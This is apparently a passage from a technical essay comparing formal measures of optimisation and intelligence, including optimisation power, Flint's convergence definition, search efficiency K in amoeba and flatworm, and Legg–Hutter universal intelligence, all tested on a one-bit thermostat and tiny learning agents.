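A policy can also succeed from some starting temperatures and fail from others. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the score over the outcomes that the action produces. Suppose the room is equally likely to start at any of its five temperatures and the observer checks it after one step. A heater that switches at random leaves all five temperatures equally likely, so it serves as the baseline here.

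| Heater | Chance of being in the band after one step | Average optimisation power | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | 4/5 | 1.06 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Always on | 2/5 | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Always off | 2/5 | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Heat when warm | 0 | 0 | −0.74 bits |
| Random switching | 2/5 | 0.53 bits | 0 |

The average puts the policies in a sensible order, but it gives random switching half a bit even when random switching is compared with itself. This is because good luck raises the score and bad luck doesn't lower it. *Optimisation Measures*, a follow-up from August 2023, raises the same objection more generally. Expected utility is a number for how good an outcome is, averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by their probability. The paper requires a score of zero whenever an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and Yudkowsky's measure fails this condition.

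The follow-up states six formal conditions for the score. The score should change continuously. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number should not change it, and neither should adding a constant to them, because neither operation affects which gambles an agent prefers. It should be zero when expected utility is unchanged and rise whenever expected utility rises. The score of an action should be the average of the scores of its outcomes. The post proves that every measure satisfying all six conditions is expected utility on a rescaled axis, so such a measure would give no insight that utilities don't already give.

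The earlier post tried to adapt Yudkowsky's formula to utilities by measuring each one from the worst outcome. This makes the score depend on disasters that never happen. Adding "the house burns down" to the thermostat's list of outcomes, with zero probability and a very low utility, can bring its score arbitrarily close to zero, because nearly all the credit then goes to avoiding a fire that had no chance of starting.

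Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, suggested giving up the condition about averages. One starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether for good or ill. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. *Optimisation Measures* measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the default distribution and p′ is any distribution with at least as much expected utility as the agent achieved, the score is the minimum over p′ of

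D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) ÷ p′(x))

For "heat when cold" after one step, p has 2/5 of its probability in the band, and the nearest acceptable p′ has 4/5. The sum is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.2), or 0.55 bits. Random switching now scores zero, as it should. "Heat when warm" gets a negative score, whose magnitude is the size of the smallest disturbance that would undo the damage.

This repair also has an odd result, because the divergence is infinite once the thermostat has settled. The room is then never outside the band, so p′ must give probability zero to temperatures that have positive probability under p. A thermostat that failed once in a million steps would still get a finite score. Swapping p and p′ in the formula gives 1.32 bits for the settled thermostat, the same as Yudkowsky's measure, but all of these numbers still depend on p.

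### Bottle caps, fuses and backups

Under measures with a baseline, a system tends to get credit for anything that would go worse without it. Filan (2018) argued in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that this can't be what makes something an optimiser. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than with no cap or one full of holes, but the cap is only a rigid object that some optimiser made for that purpose.

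Filan conceded that Yudkowsky has an answer to this. Besides the score, Yudkowsky required that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation. If a coin always comes up heads, one can say so without attributing a goal to it. The cap fails this test because "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it well enough. The one-bit thermostat can earn a respectable score, but it isn't worth describing as an optimiser either, since two bits are enough to specify its policy.

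Filan's other example is harder to dismiss in this way. It seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, even though the liver is complicated and he would earn no money if it stopped working. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the balance much. The fuse in the thermostat's circuit is a simpler example. If someone removes the fuse, the room falls to 1, so comparing what happens with and without it gives the fuse as much credit for keeping the room in the comfort band as the thermostat gets.

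Comparing outcomes with and without the agent can also give the agent too little credit. In Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), a good player is trying to win a game of Go. Without the player's knowledge, a champion will take over if the moves become bad or the player disappears. The player's side would be more likely to win if the player vanished, but that doesn't mean the player is trying to lose. Similarly, if a house has a second thermostat that switches on when the first one fails, removing the first wouldn't change the temperature, even though the first is the one controlling it.

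Filan thought a good definition should depend on how a system works inside, so that one could check a program for optimisation without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that nobody had developed such a definition, as far as he knew. Others looked to behaviour instead. One reply to Filan imagines a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, determined to stay on the bottle. It would stay on in a wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including hostile ones. Another reply requires some awareness of a system's state, at least two ways of affecting it, and a connection between them that tends to increase some objective. The one-bit thermostat only just meets this standard, and a bottle cap fails it because it has no sensor and can do only one thing.

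### Optimisation as convergence

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. This definition involves no comparison with a world without the agent. The system must include both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on, so analysing the thermostat means including the heater, the room and a power supply.

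One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or produce nonsense after a change like that. Billiard balls don't recover either, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

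The bottle cap fails because the target set is no smaller than the basin (both are water inside the bottle), and because a molecule that gets out doesn't come back. For the liver, Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which part does the optimising. A person earning money in an economy is an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it, but no single part needs to do the optimising, just as neither a planet nor its star alone does the orbiting. The same answer works for the fuse. It also works for the backup thermostat, because the room still returns to the band after a disturbance, whichever device is controlling the heating.

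The definition includes many things that nobody would call an agent. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system, as are a galaxy whose central black hole keeps drawing in matter and a large planet that pulls smaller ones into itself. Flint accepts simple cases like the ball as weak examples, which differ from stronger ones in robustness. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom will get it there even if someone builds a wall across the slope.

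"Heat when cold" qualifies easily, because the room moves from any of five possible temperatures to a target set of two, and returns there after any one-off change in temperature. But a heater stuck off does better, because it brings the room from any of the five temperatures to just one, a target half the size of the thermostat's.

The broken heater is also more robust than the thermostat. If a window is left open, the thermostat's room can end up at 1, outside the band, while the room with the broken heater still goes to 1, only faster. Judged by the size of its target and its resistance to draughts, the broken heater is the better optimising system. The thermostat is better only when an observer adds that people want temperatures of 2 and 3. Yudkowsky's measure includes this as a preference ordering, whereas Flint's definition uses whatever target the system has.

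Flint's concept of retargetability helps here. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change would make it converge on a different target. A few altered memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different part of its valley. The thermostat is retargetable through its sensor's switching point, which has four settings within the room's range, with the targets 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 5. If the switching point is so low that every temperature reads warm, the heater stays off, and if it is so high that every temperature reads cold, the heater stays on. The broken heater therefore behaves just like a working thermostat with an extreme setting, but it lacks the other settings. This difference would show in the room's temperature only if someone adjusted the device.

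The comparison also depends on how one divides the states. If the only categories are too cold (1), comfortable (2 and 3), and too hot (4 and 5), both systems converge on one category out of three, so they tie. If one records only the sensor's reading, the thermostat's room alternates between cold and warm forever. Its target then includes every possible reading, so it isn't an optimising system, while the broken heater still converges on "cold". Flint insists on using physical configurations, to avoid studying only the inert part of a system, but this doesn't settle how finely to divide them or how to compare the sizes of two sets.

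A later review of *The ground of optimization* points out that mathematicians already call its central concept an attractor, a set of states that a system settles into from nearby states. The reviewer also argues that mentioning perturbations adds nothing, because a push that leaves the system inside the basin can't stop it from converging. The more serious complaint is that the definition omits learning, which lets an agent steer a whole class of worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The one-bit thermostat can't do this. If someone rewires the room so that "on" cools it and "off" warms it, the rule "heat when cold" drives the temperature to 1 or 5, and the thermostat never corrects the mistake.

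### The cost of a blind search

Biologists face a similar problem when they call cells intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose measuring the intelligence of living things by how much searching they avoid. They adapt the idea of a problem space from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 work on human problem solving. A problem space has five parts:

- the states that the system can be in, including the goal states
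- operators, the moves between states, each with a cost
- constraints, which rule out impossible moves
- an evaluation, which gives the value of each state
- a horizon, the number of steps the system looks ahead

The search efficiency K compares the expected cost of reaching a goal state by moving at random with the cost of getting there by the system's own policy:

K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search ÷ cost of the agent's search)

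A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient. One point equals 3.32 bits.

For the thermostat, the states are the five temperatures, the operators are one step of heating and one step without it, and the goal is the comfort band. A blind searcher is a heater that switches at random. It needs an average of two steps to reach the band from 1, four from 4, and six from 5. If these three starts are equally likely, the average is four steps. The rule "heat when cold" needs one step from 1, one from 4, and two from 5, for an average of 4/3. The rule is therefore three times as efficient as blind search, so K = log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48.

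Even here, K depends on details of the blind search. A random heater wastes steps by cooling a room that is already at 1 or heating one that is already at 5. If the constraints forbid these moves, the random heater's average falls to 8/3 steps and K falls to 0.30. If we measure fuel instead of time, counting only steps with the heater on, K rises to 0.78.

K also doesn't measure what happens after the room reaches the band. When the room starts at 4 or 5, a heater stuck off gets it there as fast as the thermostat does, and both have a K of 0.52. The thermostat then holds the room in the band, while the broken heater lets it sink to 1. If the room starts at 1, the broken heater never gets it to the band, so its average time over the three starts is infinite. K therefore measures how quickly an agent reaches a goal, but a regulator spends most of its time staying at one.

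### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate K for two organisms. The first is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. It has to travel about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres. They base the blind search time on the rate at which the cells wander when they aren't following a signal, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives about 17,500 seconds, or nearly five hours. They put the amoeba's actual time at about 100 seconds. The ratio is between 150 and 200, so K is about 2.2.

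This baseline comes from measurements of real cells, and it somewhat understates how long a blind search for food would take. The formula gives roughly the time a wandering cell takes to get that far from its starting point in any direction, and finding one particular patch of food would take longer. Another common version of the formula halves the blind time, which lowers K to between 1.9 and 2.0.

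The figure of 100 seconds looks less reliable, because it implies a speed of one micrometre per second. Elsewhere in the paper, the amoeba extends a pseudopod (a temporary bulge used for crawling) of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If each pseudopod moved the cell forward by its full length, one after another, the trip would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5. Either way, the amoeba does better than chance by a factor of tens or hundreds.

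The other organism is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. Barium chloride in the water destroys the heads of most of these worms within three days. Worms left in the solution grow new, barium-tolerant heads by day 37. In a 2019 experiment, the levels of about 2,700 gene transcripts differed between the new heads and normal ones.

Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to find the right combination of ten genes among these 2,700, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. They also suppose that each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tries a new combination every 30 hours, the time a cell takes to divide. Trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, while the real worm takes 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. This gives a K of about 21. They describe this as a minimum, arguing that the true space is larger than 2,700 genes and that letting all the cells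 search in parallel already speeds up the blind search.

The number ten isn't a measurement, though, and almost the whole result comes from it. Keeping all their other assumptions and changing only the number of genes gives:

| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 43.7 |

A population of 100,000 cells that each try one combination every 30 hours can make about three million attempts in 37 days. There are 3.6 million pairs of genes among 2,700, so a blind search would take about as long as the worm does if the right pair were enough, and would be faster than the worm if a single gene were enough.

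The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations of ten worked, K would fall from 21 to 15. And it assumes that nine correct genes are no better than none. If each correct change helped a little, cells could find the ten one at a time, without searching through a huge number of combinations.

The figure of 2,700 is uncertain too. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, a later study of worms in barium, notes that the 2019 experiment didn't control for changes in gene activity caused by regeneration itself. Some of the 2,700 may have changed because the worm was growing a head. If only a tenth of them changed because of the barium, K would be about 11.

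Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used as the baseline, and they consider it an advantage that researchers must state their assumptions to calculate K. Others can then check those assumptions. The amoeba's K deserves more confidence than the flatworm's because it compares two things that biologists can time. The flatworm's K of 21 compares a measured time with an invented search, so it can't show that the worm is a better searcher than the amoeba.

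### Is efficient search enough for cognition?

Chis-Ciure and Levin offer K as a way out of a dispute over whether cells and tissues have cognition, which is partly a dispute about experiments. A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found limited evidence, some of which hadn't replicated, that single cells can learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs did. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that such experiments are difficult, but see no sharp line between simple learning and cognition. However, *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) re-examines Beatrice Gelber's neglected experiments on conditioning in the single-celled *Paramecium aurelia* and argues that the old criticisms of them may not hold. K can't help to settle whether single cells learn, because an amoeba would have the same K whether it had learned to follow cyclic AMP or had always done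 so.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to applying terms like "memory" or "decision" freely across different branches of life. In her view, a cognitive function belongs to the biological structures that carry it out and to the lineage in which they evolved. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that every problem space uses the costs and constraints of a particular organism, and that a cognitive term should be judged by whether applying it leads to new discoveries. Those costs and constraints tie the amoeba's estimate to amoeba biology, but the flatworm's estimate is much less tied to flatworm biology because the number that matters most in it has no biological source.

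The philosopher Fred Adams argues that adaptive behaviour is not enough for cognition, which also requires internal states that represent things, represent them under one description rather than another, and can be wrong. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, treats Adams's critique as a version of the worry that biological approaches count too much as cognition. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another flatworm experiment. A brief drug treatment can change the pattern of voltages across a worm's body while leaving it with a single, normal head. If researchers later cut the worm, it grows two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the voltage pattern as a stored representation of the body the worm should build, because it differs from the body the worm has.

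This is a better reply to Adams than K is. The voltage pattern is at least a candidate for a representation, since it can differ from the worm's present shape and controls what the worm grows next. K doesn't measure representation, and Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that it isn't the same as cognition in Adams's sense. They still end by asking what cognition is, if it isn't what they have measured. The one-bit thermostat makes this challenge easier to resist, because it has a K of 0.48 even though nothing in it represents a comfortable room.

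## Can a universal measure of intelligence score a very small agent?

Optimisation power and search efficiency both score an agent on a goal that an observer has already chosen. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid that choice by scoring an agent on a vast range of goals at once. They condensed many informal definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

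Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment.
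- K(μ) is the environment's description length in bits on some fixed universal computer, the reference machine. (It has nothing to do with Chis-Ciure and Levin's K.)
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. In this formula, each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter defend this as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers, but its next value is 58. The weights favour agents that predict the simpler pattern.

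A complex environment isn't always difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly.

The cap on total reward keeps V finite without a separate rule for how much future rewards count. An environment can stay within the cap by giving a reward of 1/2 for success in the first step, 1/4 in the second, and so on. No program can compute K for every environment, so Υ is a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test.

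### Why the measure needs a reward

An experimenter can't explain a task to a rat, and so rewards it with food for doing the right thing. Legg and Hutter also use rewards to test machines, because they can't assume that a machine understands instructions. They admit that this doesn't separate the ability to solve a task from the ability to find out what the task is.

The reward is part of the environment, so a room that rewards temperatures 2 and 3 and a room that rewards 5 are different environments, even if the heater works identically in both. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent receives "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1, or "hot" with 0.3. The one-bit thermostat would receive only the words. The formula still gives it a score, because a policy can ignore rewards, but the thermostat can't adjust to the temperatures a particular room rewards.

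Suppose five rooms differ only in which temperature is rewarded, with a different one of five temperatures rewarded in each room. The thermostat can't detect the rewards, so it produces the same temperatures in all five rooms. At each step, the current temperature is rewarded in exactly one room, so the thermostat's average reward across the rooms is 1/5 per step. Every other policy that reads only the sensor gets the same average, however much memory it has.

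An agent that saw the rewards could do much better. It could hold the room at 1 or 5 if either was rewarded. It could reach 2, 3 or 4 only every second step, because the temperature can't stay constant there. Its long-run average reward across the five temperatures would be (1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + 1)/5, or 0.7.

The measure also gives low scores to specialists, even those that do their one job very well. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, collects nearly all the reward that chess offers, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, takes the most promising action 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. The thermostat's task is simpler than chess and so has more weight, but it is still only one of infinitely many environments.

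In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) calculated an exact score for agents that, like the thermostat, ignore rewards. They allowed punishments as well as rewards, on a scale from −1 to 1. Every environment then has an opposite, in which each reward becomes a punishment of the same size and vice versa. They also required a symmetric reference machine, on which an environment and its opposite have descriptions of the same length and therefore equal weight in the score. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both, so its results in the two cancel and its total is exactly 0.

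All four of the thermostat's reactive policies therefore score 0, as does a heater that switches at random. A chess program that reads the board but never the reward would also score 0. This is reasonable for a measure of adaptability, because if comfort were penalized instead of rewarded, the thermostat would do as badly as it now does well. But the measure can't distinguish "heat when cold" from "heat when warm", the difference that matters most to anyone in the room.

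### The smallest learner

An agent can do much better than the thermostat without being any bigger. For example, an agent could have one input bit for the reward, one output bit to select option A or B, and one bit of memory for its last choice. It repeats a choice that was rewarded and switches after one that wasn't, a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift". As a Moore machine, it has two states, one for each option, and changes state only when it receives no reward.

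Suppose one option always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A constant policy earns everything in one case and nothing in the other, for an average of 1/2. The learner has to guess first. If it guesses right, it earns n points in n steps, and if it guesses wrong, it earns n − 1. Its average per step over the two cases is therefore

(n + n − 1) ÷ 2n = 1 − 1/(2n)

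This is 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two, and 0.95 after ten. No agent of any size can do better, because every agent must guess on the first step.

The learner does worse when rewards are unreliable. Suppose the better option gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2. The learner repeats its choice after a reward and switches after getting nothing, so it stays with the better option with probability 0.8 and leaves the worse one with probability 0.8. From the second step on, it therefore chooses the better option 80% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per step. Choosing at random would average 0.5, and always choosing the better option would average 0.8. The learner never reaches 0.8 because it remembers only the latest result, so a single unlucky one makes it leave the better option.

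Legg and Hutter's cap on rewards also reduces the learner's advantage. If the good option gives a reward of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, the learner receives a total of 1 if its first guess is correct and 1/2 if it is wrong. It averages 3/4 over the two cases, however long it runs, while a constant policy averages 1/2. Hibbard (2008) objected in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that lucky choices in the early steps of simple environments can count for more than good choices in difficult ones.

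The learner also does very poorly in some environments. In the table below, the good option either stays the same or alternates, and each policy starts with A. The numbers are points earned in four steps.

| Policy | A always pays | B always pays | A, B, A, B pay in turn | B, A, B, A pay in turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
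| Win-shift, lose-stay | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| A after a win, B after a loss | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

When the rewarded option alternates, the learner keeps losing because each time it switches after a loss, the reward moves back to the option it just left. Over these four games, it earns no more reward than a policy that never learns. The opposite rule, win-shift, lose-stay, does badly where the learner does well and vice versa.

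On Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine, where punishments replace missing rewards, these two opposite rules have scores of equal size and opposite sign. The weights of all the other environments determine which score is positive. Alexander and Hutter also consider ignoring the sign, because someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know as much as someone who gets them all right. They regard the signed and unsigned scores as equally valid. The signed score measures performance, while the unsigned score measures how consistently an agent gets extreme results in either direction.

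### When every agent ties

The learner beats a constant policy only if steady reward patterns have more weight than alternating ones. If all 16 possible four-step reward patterns had equal weight, every agent would average exactly 1/2. At every step, half of the patterns consistent with the rewards so far would reward A next and half would reward B, so past rewards wouldn't help an agent predict the next one.

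The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready similarly show that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. *Universal Intelligence* argues that the theorems don't apply, because its measure doesn't weight environments equally.

Hibbard considered environments that are finite-state machines which never return to a state they have left, and gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states. He showed that every agent then gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards.

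To prove this, Hibbard considers any state of the environment and any action the agent might take in it. Each machine that gives one reward at that point has a counterpart that differs only in giving another reward there. The two machines behave alike until the agent reaches that point, and the agent can reach it only once, so it can't have learned which machine it is in. Every possible reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent does.

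The five-temperature example produces a tie because the thermostat can't observe rewards. In Hibbard's result, the agents do observe them, but past rewards carry no information about later ones.

Hibbard argued that the condition that states never repeat holds for the physical universe, because some irreversible process is always occurring somewhere. People still learn, because they recognise new situations as similar to old ones. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must give more weight to environments in which the past helps to predict the future. This supports Legg and Hutter's decision to use unequal weights, but does not settle what those weights should be.

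### Dependence on the reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine. Each bit of difference in description length changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a difference of only ten bits can make the environment count 1,024 times as much. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine would matter little, because they expected the differences to be small for reasonable machines.

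Even two bits can matter for small agents. Compare win-stay, lose-shift with a more patient learner that switches only after two losses in a row, which takes four states instead of two. These are their average earnings per step over ten steps, starting from a random option:

| Learner | One option always pays | Options pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches after one loss | 0.95 | 0.66 |
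| Switches after two losses | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The patient learner wastes an extra step when its first guess is wrong, but one unlucky result doesn't make it abandon the better option. The simpler learner scores higher if the reliable and unreliable games have equal weight. But if the reliable games' descriptions are two bits longer, those games have a quarter of the unreliable games' weight, and the patient learner scores higher even though neither learner has changed.

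Hibbard gave a more extreme example. He built a reference machine on which the one-symbol program "1" produces an environment of his choice. Programs that start with one to nine zeros and then a 1 do nothing. If a program starts with ten zeros, the machine runs the rest of it as an ordinary computer would. The chosen environment has a one-bit description, so it gets a weight of 1/2, while all the others together get less than 1/1,000.

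Suppose the favourite environment is a room that starts at temperature 2 and gives rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps in the comfort band. The thermostat receives the full reward there and scores at least 0.5. No possible agent scores above 0.501, so by this measure the thermostat is practically the most intelligent agent possible. If the favourite room instead starts at temperature 5 and rewards that temperature, the "always on" agent is practically the most intelligent.

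Alexander and Hutter's symmetry requirement blocks this trick, because the room that punishes comfort would have the same weight as the room that rewards it. But they also show how to make any reference machine symmetric, by starting each program with a keyword that determines whether to reverse the rewards. Applied to Hibbard's machine, this gives the favourite room and its opposite a quarter of the weight each. The thermostat's score drops to 0, but the ranking of agents that respond to rewards still depends mostly on those two rooms.

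Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the problem affects every computable policy. For any such policy, they construct an environment that behaves like a mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but stops all rewards forever the first time the agent deviates. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, deviating loses the agent almost all of its expected reward, and the chosen policy, even one that does nothing, gets an intelligence score as close to the maximum as one likes.

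The same construction applies to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which nobody can build because it needs unlimited computation. AIXI by definition has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but its score on a different machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Leike and Hutter also built a machine on which all policies score the same if the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime. Each program begins with a string of bits, one for each step of the agent's life, and the machine reverses the agent's choice wherever the bit is 1. These strings are all the same length and so have equal weight, so every policy does as well on average as tossing a coin. In the game where A is always rewarded, every possible pattern of rewards gets equal weight, so win-stay, lose-shift scores no better than a constant policy.

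Leike and Hutter call both machines unnatural. On the machine that produces ties, for instance, even the shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

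Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate an agreed standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs. This only moves the problem to the choice of standard. It also gives less protection when the favoured policy is simple, because Leike and Hutter's estimate of the length of the program the standard machine needs to simulate the biased one includes the length of the policy's description. A thermostat's policy has a very short description.

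Pareto optimality compares policies without weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard when the set includes all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that follows their shared history until they first differ, then rewards the policy forever and gives the rival no reward. "Always off" is therefore Pareto optimal.

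Alexander and Hutter suggest that depending on the machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, one could choose a machine on which chess problems have short descriptions. By the same reasoning, one could measure intelligence at temperature control with a machine on which heated rooms have short descriptions. This is a sensible way to use the formula, but it no longer avoids choosing goals, since whoever picks the machine decides which goals count.

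### Two careless gardeners

Exact scores other than 0 are rare. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2024) gives some, using a reference machine that is symmetric except for one environment and its opposite. For agents that ignore rewards, the contributions of all other environments cancel, so the score depends only on that environment. If its description is one bit long and its opposite's is two, the score is (1/2 − 1/4) × V, or V/4, where V is the reward the agent expects in that environment.

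The main example is a "Garden of Eden" environment that gives a reward of 1 at the start and takes it back the first time the agent performs a forbidden action. If the forbidden action is turning on a heater, "always off" scores 1/4 and "always on" scores 0. "Heat when cold" scores 1/4 if the environment never sends the reading "cold", and 0 if it is certain to send it eventually.

Suppose one agent performs the forbidden action with a probability of 1% at each step, and another with a probability of 99%. Given unlimited time, both are certain to perform it eventually, so both score 0. After 100 steps, however, the first has a 37% chance of not having performed it, and the second has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁰⁰, so anyone who needed an agent for a limited time would choose the first.

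Alexander and Pedersen attribute the paradox to the number system used for scores. They propose using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that the 1% agent can outrank the 99% agent by an infinitely small amount. They agree that the machine is contrived, but they conjecture that ordinary machines contain similar hidden ties. They also acknowledge that giving later rewards less weight would remove the paradox. This remedy seems more useful for minimal agents, because real thermostats run for a limited time and a difference that shows up within 100 steps shouldn't become infinitely small.

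### Limiting the environments

Hibbard's remedy was to set lower and upper limits on the size of environments. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so complex ones can have more than negligible weight. To avoid the tie, he proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables. Short programs in such a language tend to respond similarly to similar actions, which gives an agent something to learn from.

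Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, share the worry about tiny environments. They estimate that about 16 environments with descriptions of four bits or less would have around 95% of the weight in Legg and Hutter's measure. But they object that a lower limit on environment complexity makes it hard to test subjects of low intelligence, and that nobody knows where to set it. This is a serious problem for minimal agents, because the two-option game is about the simplest environment in which learning helps. A limit that excluded it would remove the one environment where win-stay, lose-shift does as well as any agent can.

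"Measuring universal intelligence: Towards an anytime intelligence test" proposes a test that adjusts the complexity of its environments to the subject's level. The test can stop at any moment with an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Each environment lasts for a limited number of steps. The test replaces description length with a computable measure of complexity that also counts how slowly the environment responds.

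The test also leaves out environments in which the agent's actions stop affecting its rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call an environment reward-sensitive if, at every point, the agent still has two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. The two-option game passes with a limit of one step. The room that gives a reward for being in the comfort band passes with a limit of two, because it takes two steps to cool from 5 to 3. The Garden of Eden fails because no action affects the rewards after the first forbidden one. Leike and Hutter's environment in which rewards stop forever also fails.

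Excluding these environments removes the most extreme punishments, but it doesn't determine the weights of the remaining environments. Both games in the comparison of one-loss and two-loss learners are reward-sensitive if one applies the definition to expected rewards. The ranking of the two learners therefore still depends on each game's weight.

### Judging an agent by its worst environment

Zimmermann and colleagues use no weights. They define an arena as a set of agents, a set of environments, and a score for each pairing, such as total reward or the chance of survival. An agent's loss in an environment is how far its score falls below the best score any agent in the set achieves there. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss across the environments is as small as possible. If both sets are finite, at least one Gödel agent exists.

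In each of the four games in the earlier table, some two-state machine earns all four points, so an agent's loss is four minus its score. If the arena has only the two games with steady payments, the largest loss is 4 for "always A", 2 for "A after a win, B after a loss", and 1 for win-stay, lose-shift. Any deterministic agent must guess wrong in one of these two games and lose at least 1 point, so win-stay, lose-shift is a Gödel agent.

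Adding the two alternating games reverses the result. The learner earns nothing in one of them, so its largest loss rises to 4. The reactive policy "A after a win, B after a loss" never loses more than 2, so it beats the learner, even though it is as simple as the thermostat's policy and most people would consider the learner smarter. It is also a Gödel agent, because a deterministic agent that guesses wrong on the first step can't yet know whether the payments are steady or alternating, and so must guess again.

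This method needs no reference machine, but its results depend on the choice of environments instead. It also considers only each agent's worst case. An agent with enough memory to recognise the pattern after two steps would earn 12 points in the four games instead of 10, but its largest loss would still be 2. The method would show the difference only in longer games.

Zimmermann and colleagues used this measure in a simulation of random machines. The smallest worst-case loss fell with each added state, but by a smaller amount each time. Each of their 500 environments had five states, four possible inputs and six possible outputs. Each environment state had a random score from 0 to 10, and an agent's result was its average score per step.

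The total improvement was modest, with losses staying between about 5.4 and 6 points. Even the best eight-state agent in the sample fell more than five points short of the leader in at least one environment.

Sampling may explain part of the levelling off. An agent for these environments needs six inputs and four outputs, so there are only 65,536 two-state machines with a fixed starting state. The simulation's 100,000 random draws per size would find more than three-quarters of them. There are over 10⁴⁸ such machines with eight states, so the same number of draws would almost certainly miss the best ones. A search that improved promising machines step by step, instead of drawing them all at random, could show how much each additional state can add to the score.

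## When does a goal explain behaviour better than a mechanism?

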